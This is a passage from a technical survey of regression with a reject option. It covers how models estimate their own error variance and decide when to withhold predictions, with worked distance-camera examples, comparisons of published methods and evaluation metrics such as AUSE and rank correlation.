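Denis and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets. The airfoil dataset has 1,503 measurements from aerodynamic and acoustic tests, and the task is to predict the noise level in decibels from five features. The aquatic toxicity dataset has 546 observations, and the task is to predict from eight features how poisonous a substance is to a small fish. In each of 100 random splits, they used half of the data to fit the two models, 20% as unlabelled data to set the threshold, and 30% for testing.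 They tried three algorithms for each of the two models: nearest neighbours, random forests (which average many decision trees) and support vector machines (which fit a smooth function and ignore small errors).

The actual rejection rates were very close to the requested ones for every algorithm. The errors of the random forest and the nearest-neighbour model fell on both datasets as the system rejected more inputs. On the airfoil data, rejecting half of the inputs halved the random forest's error.

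Unlike the other models' errors, the support vector machine's error on the toxicity data did not fall steadily as the rejection rate rose. Denis and colleagues suspected a poor variance estimate, so they kept the support vector machine as the predictor and used a random forest to estimate the variance. The error then fell as the theory predicts. The predictions were identical and only the choice of which to reject had changed, so this result supports their suspicion, though it doesn't prove it.

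### Errors measured on the training data

The second step of the plug-in method is weak because it uses the predictor's errors on the data it was trained on, which are usually smaller than its errors on new inputs. A flexible predictor can nearly memorise the training data, and the second model then learns from errors that are almost all close to zero.

The plug-in method was the simpler score that performed much worse than refitting when the predictor was an ensemble of decision trees. In the comparison on 69 tabular datasets by Pugnana and colleagues, it came close enough to the requested answer rate in only about 41% of runs, compared with roughly 90% or more for the other methods. On datasets with fewer than 1,000 examples, it did so in 8.8%.

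Pugnana and colleagues blame overfitting for the missed answer rates, but that can't be the whole explanation. A threshold set on fresh inputs should give roughly the right answer rate even if the score is useless, unless many inputs have the same score. Such ties could easily happen when a second model learns from errors that are all near zero. The tiny random numbers that Denis and colleagues add would probably have prevented some of the misses.

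Pugnana and colleagues also tested a simple fix. They split the training data into five parts, fitted the predictor on four, and measured its errors on the fifth. Repeating this for each part gave them an error for every training example from a predictor that had not been fitted to it, and they fitted the second model to those errors. This version met the requested answer rate about as often as the refitting methods, but with the tree ensemble it reduced error significantly less.

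The ranking of the methods changed with the predictor. With linear regression, which can hardly memorise anything, the plug-in method ranked first, although its lead over the repaired version and the refitting method was not statistically significant. With random forests, all the methods were indistinguishable except one based on prediction intervals. With single decision trees, which overfit easily, the refitting methods were clearly better. A score that takes little compute seems to be good enough when the predictor makes similar errors on training data and new data.

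However, refitting requires a lot of computation. The default number of refits is the square root of the number of training examples, so 10,000 examples require 100 extra models. Fitting them is easy for small tables but would take far longer for a large neural network, and the comparison included no neural networks.

### Allowing for an uncertain variance estimate

Even when errors are measured on held-out data, they give a poor variance estimate where the data are sparse. Suppose only five held-out frames resemble a new frame in heavy fog, and the network was accurate on all five by chance. The estimated variance is then low, so the plug-in method accepts the prediction.

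*Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing* (Noskov, Fishkov and Panov, 2023) treats the decision to accept or reject a prediction as a statistical test. The test assumes that the variance is at least as large as the rejection penalty c, and the system accepts a prediction only if the data give enough evidence against this. The paper sets up the test this way because it treats accepting a bad prediction as worse than rejecting a good one.

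Their estimates of the mean and variance at x are weighted averages over nearby training examples. If all examples within a fixed distance of x have equal weight, and N of them lie there, the rule is to accept when

estimated variance ≤ c × (1 − z √(2/N)).

For normally distributed noise, a variance estimated from N examples has a typical relative error of √(2/N), which is about 45% for N = 10. The number z sets how cautious the test is. Setting z = 1.645 allows the test to wrongly accept 5% of inputs whose variance equals the penalty for rejection. With z = 0, the test is the same as the plug-in method.

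For a cost of 4 square metres and z = 1.645, the rule gives these limits:

| Training examples near the input | Largest estimated variance the system accepts (m²) |
|---|---|
| 5 | none |
| 10 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.07 |
| 1,000 | 3.71 |

With five neighbours, the system rejects the foggy frame however small the estimated variance is. The formula is a large-sample approximation, so the values for 5 and 10 neighbours are rough. The full method also requires a minimum density of training data around x.

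Noskov and colleagues prove that the test has its biggest advantage over the plug-in method on inputs that the system should reject. If the data around such an input x are averaged over a small enough neighbourhood, the extra cost there shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. The plug-in method lacks this guarantee for variances just above the cost, where a small estimation error leads it to accept the input. For inputs with a variance just below the cost, both methods converge slowly, and the test does worse because it wrongly rejects many of them.

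The test was tried on unfamiliar inputs by splitting the airfoil data by angle of attack, so that the training and test sets differed. About 63% of the test set came from the highest 30% of angles, which made up about 10% of the training set. More cautious settings of the test gave a lower error at the same answer rate. On a second dataset, with 8,192 computer performance records, the test also clearly outperformed the plug-in method, both on the raw features and the internal features of a small neural network.

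The test rejects every input with too few neighbours, which rules out high answer rates. A user who needs answers on 95% of frames, for example, may not be able to get them. Counting neighbours is also harder when there are many features, which is one reason to use a network's internal features instead of raw pixels.

### A tolerance calls for a different score

Everything so far depends on the use of squared error. With a tolerance, the variance can put inputs in the wrong order.

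Suppose the tolerance is 2 metres, and the predictor outputs the conditional mean for two frames. On frame A, the prediction is always off by 1 metre and is equally likely to be too high or too low. On frame B, it is exactly right 99 times in 100 and off by 5 metres the other time, again with equal probability in either direction. The variance is 1² = 1 for A and 0.01 × 5² = 0.25 for B, so a variance rule rejects A first. But only the error on B ever exceeds the tolerance, which happens once in 100 times.

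| What an error costs | Expected cost for A | Expected cost for B | Frame to reject first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its square | 1 m² | 0.25 m² | A |
| Its absolute size | 1 m | 0.05 m | A |
| 1 if above 2 m, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.01 | B |

The general rule is to reject on the expected loss at each input, whatever the loss is. Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, define this quantity for any loss function ℓ as

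g(x) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | X = x].

With squared error, g(x) is the squared bias plus the conditional variance. With a tolerance t, g(x) is the probability that the error exceeds t. The rejection cost c is then also a probability, and a cost of 0.005 would reject the prediction for frame B and accept the one for frame A. This is Chow's rule with "right" meaning "within the tolerance". *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) instead uses the expected loss beyond that of the best possible predictor, so it rejects based only on avoidable error.

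A tolerance also changes the best prediction. Suppose a blurry frame is equally likely to show a small car at 34 metres or a large one at 40 metres. The conditional mean is 37 metres, which is 3 metres off in both cases and always fails a 2-metre tolerance. Predicting either 34 or 40 succeeds half the time. If only overestimates of more than 4.7 metres count as failures, as for the braking car, predicting 34 never fails, while predicting 40 fails half the time.

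The variance is often a reasonable substitute for the probability that the error exceeds the tolerance. If the errors are normally distributed around zero at every input, a larger variance always means a higher probability of exceeding the tolerance, so both scores rank the inputs in the same order. With a tolerance of 2 metres, about 4.6% of errors exceed it when the standard deviation is 1 metre, and about 0.006% when it is 0.5 metres. The two scores disagree when some inputs have rare but large errors, for example when a network usually estimates the distance to the right car but sometimes to the one behind it.

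Rare failures are also hard to estimate. A sample of 100 frames like B has a 37% chance of containing no failure, in which case B looks as safe as A. The variance estimate has the same problem, because nearly all of B's variance comes from that one error in 100.

### The case for training both parts together

The optimal rule consists of a predictor and a rejector, which determines whether to accept each prediction. Engineers can train them one after the other, as in the plug-in method, or together.

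The argument for joint training is that errors on rejected inputs do not count against the system. A predictor trained on all the data may lose accuracy on ordinary frames by fitting a few very difficult ones that the system will reject anyway. Joint training lets the predictor concentrate on the frames the system will accept.

The difficulty is that accepting or rejecting is an abrupt choice, and neural networks learn by small adjustments to smooth quantities. Cheng and colleagues replace the choice with a smooth loss:

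(f(x) − y)² × ℓ(r(x), −1) + c(x) × ℓ(r(x), +1).

Here r(x) is the rejector's output, which is positive to accept and negative to reject, and ℓ is a standard binary classification loss with the labels +1 for accept and −1 for reject. When r(x) is strongly positive, ℓ(r(x), −1) is large and ℓ(r(x), +1) is small, so the squared error counts heavily and the rejection cost hardly counts. When r(x) is strongly negative, the rejection cost counts heavily and the squared error hardly counts. Cheng and colleagues prove that, with a suitable ℓ, minimising the combined loss gives the optimal predictor and the same accept-or-reject decisions as the variance rule.

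In practice, training can collapse. At the start, the predictor makes large errors everywhere, so the rejector quickly learns to reject everything. The weight on the squared error then drops to almost zero, and the predictor stops learning. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by training the predictor alone first. For a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, this phase took 40 of the 100 passes through the data.

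They compared their method with a plug-in method that used the same type of network, and with SelectiveNet, which trains its predictor and rejector together. At roughly matched rejection rates, the new method had the lowest error on accepted inputs in 14 of 17 comparisons on four small datasets. Many of the gaps were smaller than the variation between runs. The plug-in method fitted its variance model to training errors, so overfitting may explain its weaker results more than separate training does.

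### Why joint training can get stuck

Suppose a network begins with errors of about 20 metres on clear frames of distant cars. The conditional variance of these frames is only 1 square metre and each rejection adds 4 to the loss, so the best system would answer on all of them. But the expected squared error is about 400, so the rejector rejects them. Their errors then no longer count towards the loss, so reducing the errors from 20 metres to 19 would not lower it. The rejector would still reject the frames, because 361 is far above 4. The loss stays at 4 per frame when it could be 1.

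*When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that training can get stuck at a suboptimal predictor and rejector whenever the conditional variance is above the rejection cost for some inputs and below it for others. In some cases, no small change to the pair helps. In others, changing only the predictor or only the rejector doesn't help, so training them in turn also gets stuck. This happens because the rejector depends only on the total expected error, while changing the predictor can reduce only the bias.

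Li and colleagues instead train the predictor on all the data with ordinary squared error, and fit the rejector afterwards. This can work because the conditional mean is the best prediction at every input whatever the rejector does, so the predictor can learn it without knowing which inputs the system will reject. They prove that, as the data grow, this approach reaches the optimal predictor for any rejector.

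The proof needs a condition called weak realizability: the model must be flexible enough to represent the conditional mean. The rejector must meet a similar condition for the whole system to be optimal. Li and colleagues argue that the consistency theorems of Cheng and colleagues also depend on this condition, which Cheng and colleagues do not state.

In *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) prove guarantees for joint and separate training with any bounded loss, including for systems that pass an input to one of several experts. Their bounds contain gap terms that depend on how much the chosen type of model can represent and vanish if it can represent enough.

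### When the model is too simple

An extreme example shows what can go wrong without that condition. Suppose a model can output only one number for all frames. The car ahead is at 20 metres in 60% of frames and at 60 metres in the other 40%, and the penalty for rejecting a frame is 100 square metres. Training on all the data gives the average, 36 metres, with squared errors of 256 and 576. Both exceed 100, so the rejector withholds every prediction, for an average penalty of 100. Joint training can instead give a model that outputs 20 metres, which is exactly right for 60% of frames, and a rejector that withholds the rest, for an average penalty of 40.

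Li and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a classifier that has to separate 35 points with a straight line. The most accurate line classifies 24 points correctly, but the system has to pass 20 points to a person to get 34 right overall. Another line classifies only 21 correctly, but the system reaches the same result by passing on 15 points. A classifier that can draw curved boundaries removes this conflict between accuracy and passing on fewer points.

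For squared error, they also give a bound that holds without the condition. The extra cost of separate training, compared with the best possible system, is at most the sum of

- the average squared gap between the predictor and the conditional mean
- the average absolute error in the estimated expected loss

In the one-number example, the first term of the bound is 384 but the actual extra loss is 100, so the bound can be loose. It still shows that separate training does well when both models are accurate.

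### Comparisons on real data

Li and colleagues compared both approaches using neural networks on several small datasets, aiming to reject 30% of inputs. The table gives the mean squared error on accepted inputs for the four datasets in their main comparison. "Accepted inputs only" and "mixed" are two settings of SelectiveNet. The mixed setting also trains the predictor on all the data.

| Dataset | Joint, accepted inputs only | Joint, mixed | Separate, SelectiveNet's rejector | Separate, predicted error |
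|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 66.04 | 45.16 | 35.92 | 33.35 |
| Airfoil noise | 4.98 | 4.85 | 6.12 | 6.55 |
| Parkinson's symptoms | 11.72 | 12.13 | 13.56 | 6.94 |
| Building energy | 1.54 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 1.25 |

Joint training clearly outperformed separate training on the airfoil data, separate training did better on the concrete and Parkinson's data, and the energy results were close. Li and colleagues conclude that SelectiveNet's reputation comes more from its architecture, in which the rejector uses the predictor's internal features, than from joint training.

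In tests by Mao and colleagues, joint training had the lower error in 14 of 18 comparisons on three datasets, though the differences were often within the variation between three runs. The system could pass inputs to one, two or three experts. On the airfoil data, their basic predictor had a mean squared error of 23.35, while Vasilyev and colleagues got 23.55 with plain linear regression and 4.62 with a random forest. The basic predictor was therefore probably too simple to represent the conditional mean, which is when joint training should do better in theory.

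Vasilyev and colleagues ran a larger test of training the predictor and the error model separately, using eight datasets with four rejection costs each. They fitted the predictor on 50% of the data and a model of its squared error on another 40%, then tested on the remaining 10%. The error model therefore never learned from examples the predictor was trained on. A small neural network with a random forest as its error model matched or beat SelectiveNet in 27 of the 32 settings.

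Some of these wins are less impressive than they sound. On the concrete data, the separate system's average cost equalled the rejection cost in all four settings, so it withheld practically every prediction. It still beat SelectiveNet, whose average cost was 1.6 to 3.8 times as high because it kept giving predictions with large errors. Rejecting everything is a useful baseline because a selective system that can't beat it has no value at that rejection cost.

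On the building energy data, changing the predictor from a linear model to a random forest reduced the average cost more than making the same change to the error model. With a rejection cost of 2, a linear predictor with a linear error model had an average cost of 2.17, which is worse than rejecting everything. Replacing only the error model with a random forest lowered the cost to 1.29, while replacing only the predictor lowered it to 0.33.

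## Networks that predict their own variance

The plug-in method fits a second model to the errors of the first. A neural network can instead learn a prediction and its variance together. Nix and Weigend proposed this in 1994, and *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the de facto standard.

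The network gets one extra output, the variance head. For each camera frame, it returns a distance μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and a final function keeps the variance positive. In a depth map, this adds one number per pixel. The variance head adds very little computation, and the variance can be used directly as the error score.

### The Gaussian loss

No frame comes with a label for its variance. Each has one true distance, so the network has to learn the variance from the size of its own misses. Nix and Weigend's method assumes that the true value y follows a normal distribution around μ with variance σ², and looks for the outputs that make the observed values most likely. Taking the negative logarithm of the normal density and dropping a constant gives the loss for one example:

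L = ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² ÷ (2σ²)

A larger variance shrinks the second term but raises the first. To find the best value, average the loss over all the true distances that could lie behind the same frame. The squared residual (y − μ)² then becomes its average, R, and the loss is lowest when

σ² = R = E[(Y − μ(x))² | X = x].

The blurry frame from earlier had a conditional variance of 2.25 and a squared bias of 4, so R is 6.25. A variance output of 6.25 gives an average loss of 1.42, while an output of 1 gives 3.13 and an output of 25 gives 1.73. A variance that is too small raises the loss more than one that is too large by the same factor.

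The name "variance head" is slightly misleading because the head's target is the expected squared error, including the squared bias. The best rejection rule for an imperfect predictor compares this same quantity with the rejection cost.

Training adjusts the outputs according to the gradients of the loss:

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) ÷ σ²

∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²) ÷ (2σ⁴)

The second gradient moves the variance toward the squared residual. The division by σ² in the first gradient causes the trouble.

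### Why training neglects the worst predictions

Suppose the network's prediction is off by 10 metres on one frame and 1 metre on another, and it predicts variances of 100 and 1, which match the squared residuals. With ordinary squared error, the gradients for the mean would be 10 and 1 (leaving out a constant factor), so the worse prediction would get the larger correction. With the Gaussian loss, they are 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1 and 1 ÷ 1 = 1, so the frame with the larger error has a tenth of the influence of the other.

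This weighting makes sense if the 10-metre miss comes from an ambiguous image, because no correction would help. But early in training, many large errors are avoidable. The network fits the easy frames first, so their predicted variances shrink and their gradients grow. The difficult frames keep large variances and have steadily less influence on the shared layers, so the network treats their avoidable error as noise.

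Seitzer and colleagues showed that the Gaussian loss can make a network neglect data it fits badly. They used a sine wave with almost no noise. A network trained with squared error fitted it in about 100,000 updates, but the same kind of network trained with the Gaussian loss still missed part of the curve after 10 million. The Gaussian loss weighted the data as if points from the badly fitted region were drawn with a probability of about 0.00001 instead of 0.001. In a second experiment, a network that predicted how an object would slide when pushed neglected the most important examples, those with actual physical interaction.

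A selective system can still withhold such predictions, since a variance of 100 is consistent with a 10-metre error. But it also rejects frames that a better-trained network could have answered, which lowers the answer rate.

### Two repairs to the gradients

Seitzer and colleagues multiply the loss for each example by σ^(2β), treating this factor as a constant when computing gradients. They call the result β-NLL, after the negative log-likelihood. The gradient for the mean becomes (μ − y) ÷ σ^(2−2β), and the variance gradient is still zero at the same point as before. The two frames now compare as follows:

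| Loss | Gradient, residual 10 and variance 100 | Gradient, residual 1 and variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian loss (β = 0) | 0.1 | 1 |
| β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| β = 1 | 10 | 1 |

With β = 1, the mean gets the same gradient as under squared error. Seitzer and colleagues recommend 0.5 as usually the best compromise between accurate means and good variances. The next table gives some of their test root mean squared errors, in each dataset's own units.

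| Dataset | Plain loss | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | Squared error, no variance head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building energy | 2.25 | 1.12 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| Concrete strength | 6.08 | 5.61 | 5.55 | 4.96 |
| Yacht resistance | 1.22 | 2.35 | 2.08 | 0.78 |
| Sliding object | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0074 | 0.0068 |
| Indoor depth maps | 0.3854 | 0.3789 | 0.3845 | 0.3776 |

The repair helped a lot on the energy and sliding-object data but hurt on the yacht data, which has only 308 examples. On depth maps it hardly changed the accuracy, and the predicted distributions fitted the true depths worse than those from the plain loss. On four of the five datasets, the network without a variance head was still the most accurate.

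*Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (Stirn, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) removes this loss of accuracy altogether with two changes. It multiplies the mean's gradient by the variance, which cancels the division by the variance and leaves μ − y. It also stops the variance head's gradient from reaching the layers it shares with the mean. The mean then gets the same updates as in a network trained with squared error alone, so the two networks predict the same means if they start from the same weights and see the data in the same order.

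On 11 tabular datasets, this "faithful" method was always as accurate as the network without a variance head, as the proof requires. The plain loss matched the best accuracy on one dataset, and β-NLL with β = 0.5 did so on seven. The largest gap was on the yacht data, where the plain loss had 29 times the error. The guarantee also means that a faithful network can never be more accurate than one without a variance head. *Halo* (2026) reports that learning the variance can improve time-series point forecasts, which helps even users who don't need the variance. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found a similar benefit from the plain Gaussian loss on a particle-physics task.

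### Recent tests of the repairs

Recent studies disagree about how often the plain loss fails. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) found that a network trained with it on robot-arm data explained only 16% of the variation in the true values. Choosing the best of ten training runs raised this to 58%, training for longer raised it to 51%, and switching to β-NLL with β = 0.5 raised it to 95%. The switch also helped on the two other real datasets tested.

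Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, mostly did not see the failure. They compared the plain loss, β-NLL and the faithful method on ten properties of small molecules, people's ages in photographs and two tabular datasets, and the average errors were similar for all methods. They trained each network until its mean stopped improving, and suspect that others stop too early because they monitor the likelihood instead. Stopping too early may explain some of the reported failures, but longer training did not fix the robot-arm network.

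In tests on four measures of a molecule's energy, the faithful method's variances gave a worse likelihood than a single constant variance for all molecules. A possible reason is that layers trained only for the mean can discard information the variance head needs. For example, suppose a network predicts the distance to a car from an image, and the distance depends on the car's size in the image while the noise depends on glare. Nothing in the training makes the shared layers keep information about glare.

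For depth maps, the evidence is less encouraging. *HybridFlow* (Van Katwyk and Bergen, 2025) reports a mean squared error of 0.057 square metres for a strong indoor depth model. Versions with a variance head had errors of 0.129 with the plain loss and 0.134 with β-NLL. A version that instead models the noise with a separate generative model had an error of 0.058. *Neuromorphic Monocular Depth Estimation with Uncertainty Modeling* (Bergkvist, Rydell and colleagues, 2026) estimates depth from event cameras, whose pixels record changes in brightness. All of its networks with uncertainty outputs were less accurate than a baseline without them. In both studies the more accurate models also had a loss term for sharp depth edges, so the variance head may explain only part of the gap.

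The variances were still useful as error scores. Bergkvist and colleagues' best log-normal network had a root mean squared error of 0.59 metres over all pixels and 0.12 metres over the 10% with the lowest predicted variance.

### Training errors are too small

Changing the gradients does not solve a second problem, which the variance head shares with the plug-in method: it learns from training errors, and these are smaller than errors on new inputs. Regier (2026), in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, gives an identity for the gap. Let c be the prediction for a training input, y its training value and y′ a fresh value drawn for the same input. Then

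E[(y′ − c)²] − E[(y − c)²] = 2 Cov(y, c).

The covariance measures how much the prediction moves with its own training value. Suppose the network is trained on five nearly identical foggy frames and predicts the average of their true distances, which have a conditional variance of 2.25. Changing one distance moves the prediction by a fifth as much, so the covariance is 2.25/5 = 0.45. The expected squared residual is 1.8 on the training frames and 2.7 on a new one, so the variance head learns a value that is a third too low. If the network memorises every distance, the training residuals are zero and the variance head learns a variance near zero, although the expected squared error on new frames is 4.5.

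Regier tested this on simulated data, where a network estimated 200 hidden quantities from 200 measurements using 10,000 training examples. The predicted means became more accurate for 337 passes through the data, while the variances became steadily less realistic, so stopping early was a compromise between the two. On held-out data, squared errors averaged 1.10 times the predicted variance in one problem and 1.51 times in another. In the first problem, β-NLL and the gradient-stopping approach of Stirn and colleagues made little difference, because they still learn the mean and variance from the same examples.

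Regier's solution is cross-fitting. Ten networks each learn the mean from nine tenths of the data and predict the remaining tenth, and a variance model then learns from those held-out residuals. The ratios of squared error to predicted variance fell to 0.99 and 1.01, and the predicted means became more accurate too. Cross-fitting requires training more networks, and on an astronomy problem training took about an hour instead of under ten minutes. Pugnana and colleagues tried the same idea on tabular data with a five-part split.

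Jordahn and colleagues also found that variances learned on the training data often shrank to nearly zero, but in many cases still ranked the errors correctly. Multiplying all the variances by one number, fitted on held-out data, largely restored their size. *The segmentation ceiling* (2026) rescales variances this way after training with β-NLL to estimate how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. Rescaling keeps the variances in the same order, so it cannot change which predictions a system rejects at a given answer rate. Rescaling does matter when the system compares the variance with a rejection cost in square metres.

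Jordahn and colleagues train the mean first, freeze the network, and then fit simple variance heads to its intermediate layers using held-out data. Their method gave the best likelihood on 10 of the 13 targets. For one molecular property, it beat the jointly trained networks with only 200 held-out examples, about 0.2% of the size of the training set. The researchers say Nix and Weigend's original recipe already had a phase that fitted the variance on held-out data.

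### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting weights. If each of M networks has its own mean μₘ and variance σ²ₘ, the usual combined prediction is an equal mixture of their normal distributions. Its mean is the average prediction μ̄, and its variance is

σ²(x) = (1/M) Σ σ²ₘ(x) + (1/M) Σ (μₘ(x) − μ̄(x))².

The first term is the average predicted variance. The second is the disagreement between the members, which many researchers use to estimate avoidable error. Suppose five networks estimate a distance as 39, 41, 42, 43 and 45 metres, and their variances average 2.25. The average prediction is 42, the disagreement is (9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9) ÷ 5 = 4, and the total variance is 6.25.

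Disagreement measures how far apart the networks' predictions are, which may differ from their distance to the truth. If all five predicted 42 when the best answer was 40, the second term would be zero, but the bias would still be 2 metres. The depth models that Jiang and colleagues tested often shared errors in this way.

Ensembles can also predict too large a variance, because averaging makes the prediction more accurate but the formula doesn't reduce the variances to match. In Regier's second problem, squared errors were on average 1.51 times the predicted variance for one network and 0.29 times for an ensemble of ten. Ensembles also don't fix a poorly trained mean. Van Katwyk and Bergen's ensemble of five depth networks had a mean squared error of 0.166, worse than the 0.129 of a single network, and *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that on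 image data, ensembles did much worse with the plain loss than with β-NLL.

### Evidential regression

Running five networks takes five times the computation. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, aim to get both kinds of error from a single network. It has four outputs: the prediction γ and three positive numbers ν, α and β, where this β has nothing to do with β-NLL. Together they describe a distribution over possible means and variances. The formulas are

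irreducible error = β ÷ (α − 1)

avoidable error = β ÷ (ν(α − 1))

The outputs ν and α act like counts of imaginary observations, so a higher ν means more evidence for the mean. Training maximises the likelihood of the true values, while a penalty |y − γ|(2ν + α) reduces the evidence where predictions are wrong. On nine tabular datasets, Amini and colleagues found that the method's likelihoods were as good as or better than those of ensembles and dropout, which repeats a prediction with parts of the network randomly switched off. The method ran about three times as fast as both. On a simple curve, its estimate of avoidable error grew outside the range of the training data.

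Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, object that the likelihood can't determine all four outputs. It depends on ν and β only through the combination β(1 + ν) ÷ ν. With α = 2, this gives the same predicted distribution for all three of these settings:

| ν | β | Irreducible error | Avoidable error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
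| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The data determine the total predicted error but not how it divides into avoidable and irreducible error. The penalty favours small ν regardless of the data, which shifts the split towards avoidable error. Training stops before ν reaches zero, and Meinert and colleagues found that its final value mostly reflects how quickly the network learned each region. On data with a constant noise standard deviation of 3, the estimate of irreducible error peaked at about 0.7. They conclude that only relative differences in the avoidable-error estimate are meaningful.

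Other work supports treating the method as a rough guide. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) shows that the method's gradient shrinks to zero for examples with very high uncertainty, so the network stops learning from them. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) cites proofs that minimising this kind of loss does not correctly estimate avoidable error, but still uses the method as a heuristic. For a reject option, total uncertainty is the safer error score because it is the part that the likelihood determines.

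### Errors the variance head misses

A variance head learns about bias only where the bias appears in the training residuals. Suppose the training data contain no cars towing trailers, and the shared layers represent a trailer as the back of an ordinary car. The predicted distance will be wrong, but the predicted variance will be as small as for an ordinary car, because both outputs use the same features.

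Jordahn and colleagues explain why regression is especially prone to this. A smooth classifier has to pass through 50% on its way from one category to another, so inputs near the boundary get low confidence. But a regression network's predicted variance can stay small all the way from one group of training examples to the next, which is one reason why scores that work on test data can fail when conditions change.

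These networks can also misjudge how often rare large errors occur. For the earlier frame B, which had a 5-metre error once in 100 times, a perfect variance head would output 0.25. A normal distribution with that variance underestimates the frequency of errors above 2 metres by a factor of about 160. Even with ensembles, errors may not follow a normal distribution. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) trained such models to predict the forces on atoms, and the Gaussian loss improved their calibration on all five datasets. For water, however, the errors among predictions with similar variances were not always normally distributed.

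Replacing the normal distribution with Student's t-distribution helps match the shape of the error distribution because it allows more large errors. In tests by Seitzer and colleagues, its likelihood matched that of the best method on 10 of 12 tabular datasets, compared with 5 for β-NLL with β = 0.5. However, its predictions were less often among the most accurate. The t-distribution also still has one symmetric peak, so for the frame with a car at either 34 or 40 metres, it puts the peak at 37, where there is never a car.

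## Ranking errors and getting their size right

Jordahn and colleagues found that a network can learn variances that are far too small and still rank its errors correctly. Whether the wrong size matters depends on how the system uses the variances.

A distance camera that rejects a fixed 20% of frames based on their scores still rejects the same frames if a software bug halves every score, because its threshold is a percentile of those scores and halves too.

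Suppose instead that the system has to withhold every distance with an expected error above 3.5 metres. Among the ten invented frames A to J, this rules out I and J, which have scores of 4.0 and 6.5 and errors of 4 and 8 metres. The bug halves their scores to 2.0 and 3.25, so the system gives all ten predictions, including the one that is 8 metres off.

Using a tolerance, a rejection cost in square metres, or a safety margin added to the estimate requires good calibration, meaning scores of the right size, as well as good ranking.

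### Measuring an error score on ten frames

The usual test of ranking is the sparsification curve, which is the risk–coverage curve read from right to left, from rejecting no predictions to rejecting nearly all of them. Depth researchers usually draw it for the pixels of a single image and then average the curves over many images.

Two summary numbers come from this curve. The area under the sparsification error (AUSE) is the average gap between the score's curve and the oracle's, so lower is better. The area under the random gain (AURG) is the average gap between the score's curve and the flat line that random rejection would produce. A higher AURG is better, and a negative one means that the score does worse than chance. For the ten frames, all values are in metres:

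| Frames withheld | Average error, by score | Average error, oracle | Gap to oracle | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 1.48 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.55 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
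| 9 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.65 |
| Average | | | AUSE = 0.08 | AURG = 1.12 |

The two numbers always add up to the gap between random rejection and the oracle, here 1.20 metres.

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the scores with the order of the errors directly, without a curve. Each frame gets a rank from 1 to 10 by score and another by error, and d is the difference between the two. For n frames, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The squared differences add up to 28 here, so the correlation is 1 − 168 ÷ 990 = 0.83. Frame E, which looked easy but had a large error, and frame H, which looked hard but had a small one, account for 25 of the 28.

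Calibration needs other measures, such as level and slope. The level is the average ratio of error to score, and it should be 1. A level of 2 means errors are on average twice as large as predicted. The slope shows whether errors grow in proportion to the score. It comes from grouping the predictions by score and fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each group's average error against the logarithm of its average score. With a slope of 1, doubling the score doubles the average error, while with a slope of 0.5 it multiplies the average error by only about 1.4.

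Interval coverage is another check. If errors follow an exponential distribution, 90% of them are below 2.3 times their average, so about 90% of frames should have an error below 2.3 times their score.

The next table gives all of these for the original, halved and squared scores. Squaring also keeps the order. The slopes come from five groups of two frames.

| Measure | Original | Halved | Squared | Ideal |
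|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUSE (m) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| AURG (m) | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Rank correlation | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Level | 0.87 | 1.74 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Slope | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Errors below 2.3 × score | 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% |

All three sets of scores get the same results on the ranking measures. The squared scores also have a nearly perfect level and interval coverage, although they predict an error of 9 centimetres for frame A, where the actual error is 20 centimetres, and 42 metres for frame J, where it is 8 metres. These underestimates and overestimates cancel in the average, and only the slope shows them.

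### Why a low AUSE can mislead

AUSE is in the same units as the error, so it also depends on how accurate the model is. If a better network halved all ten errors without changing the order of the scores, AUSE would halve too.

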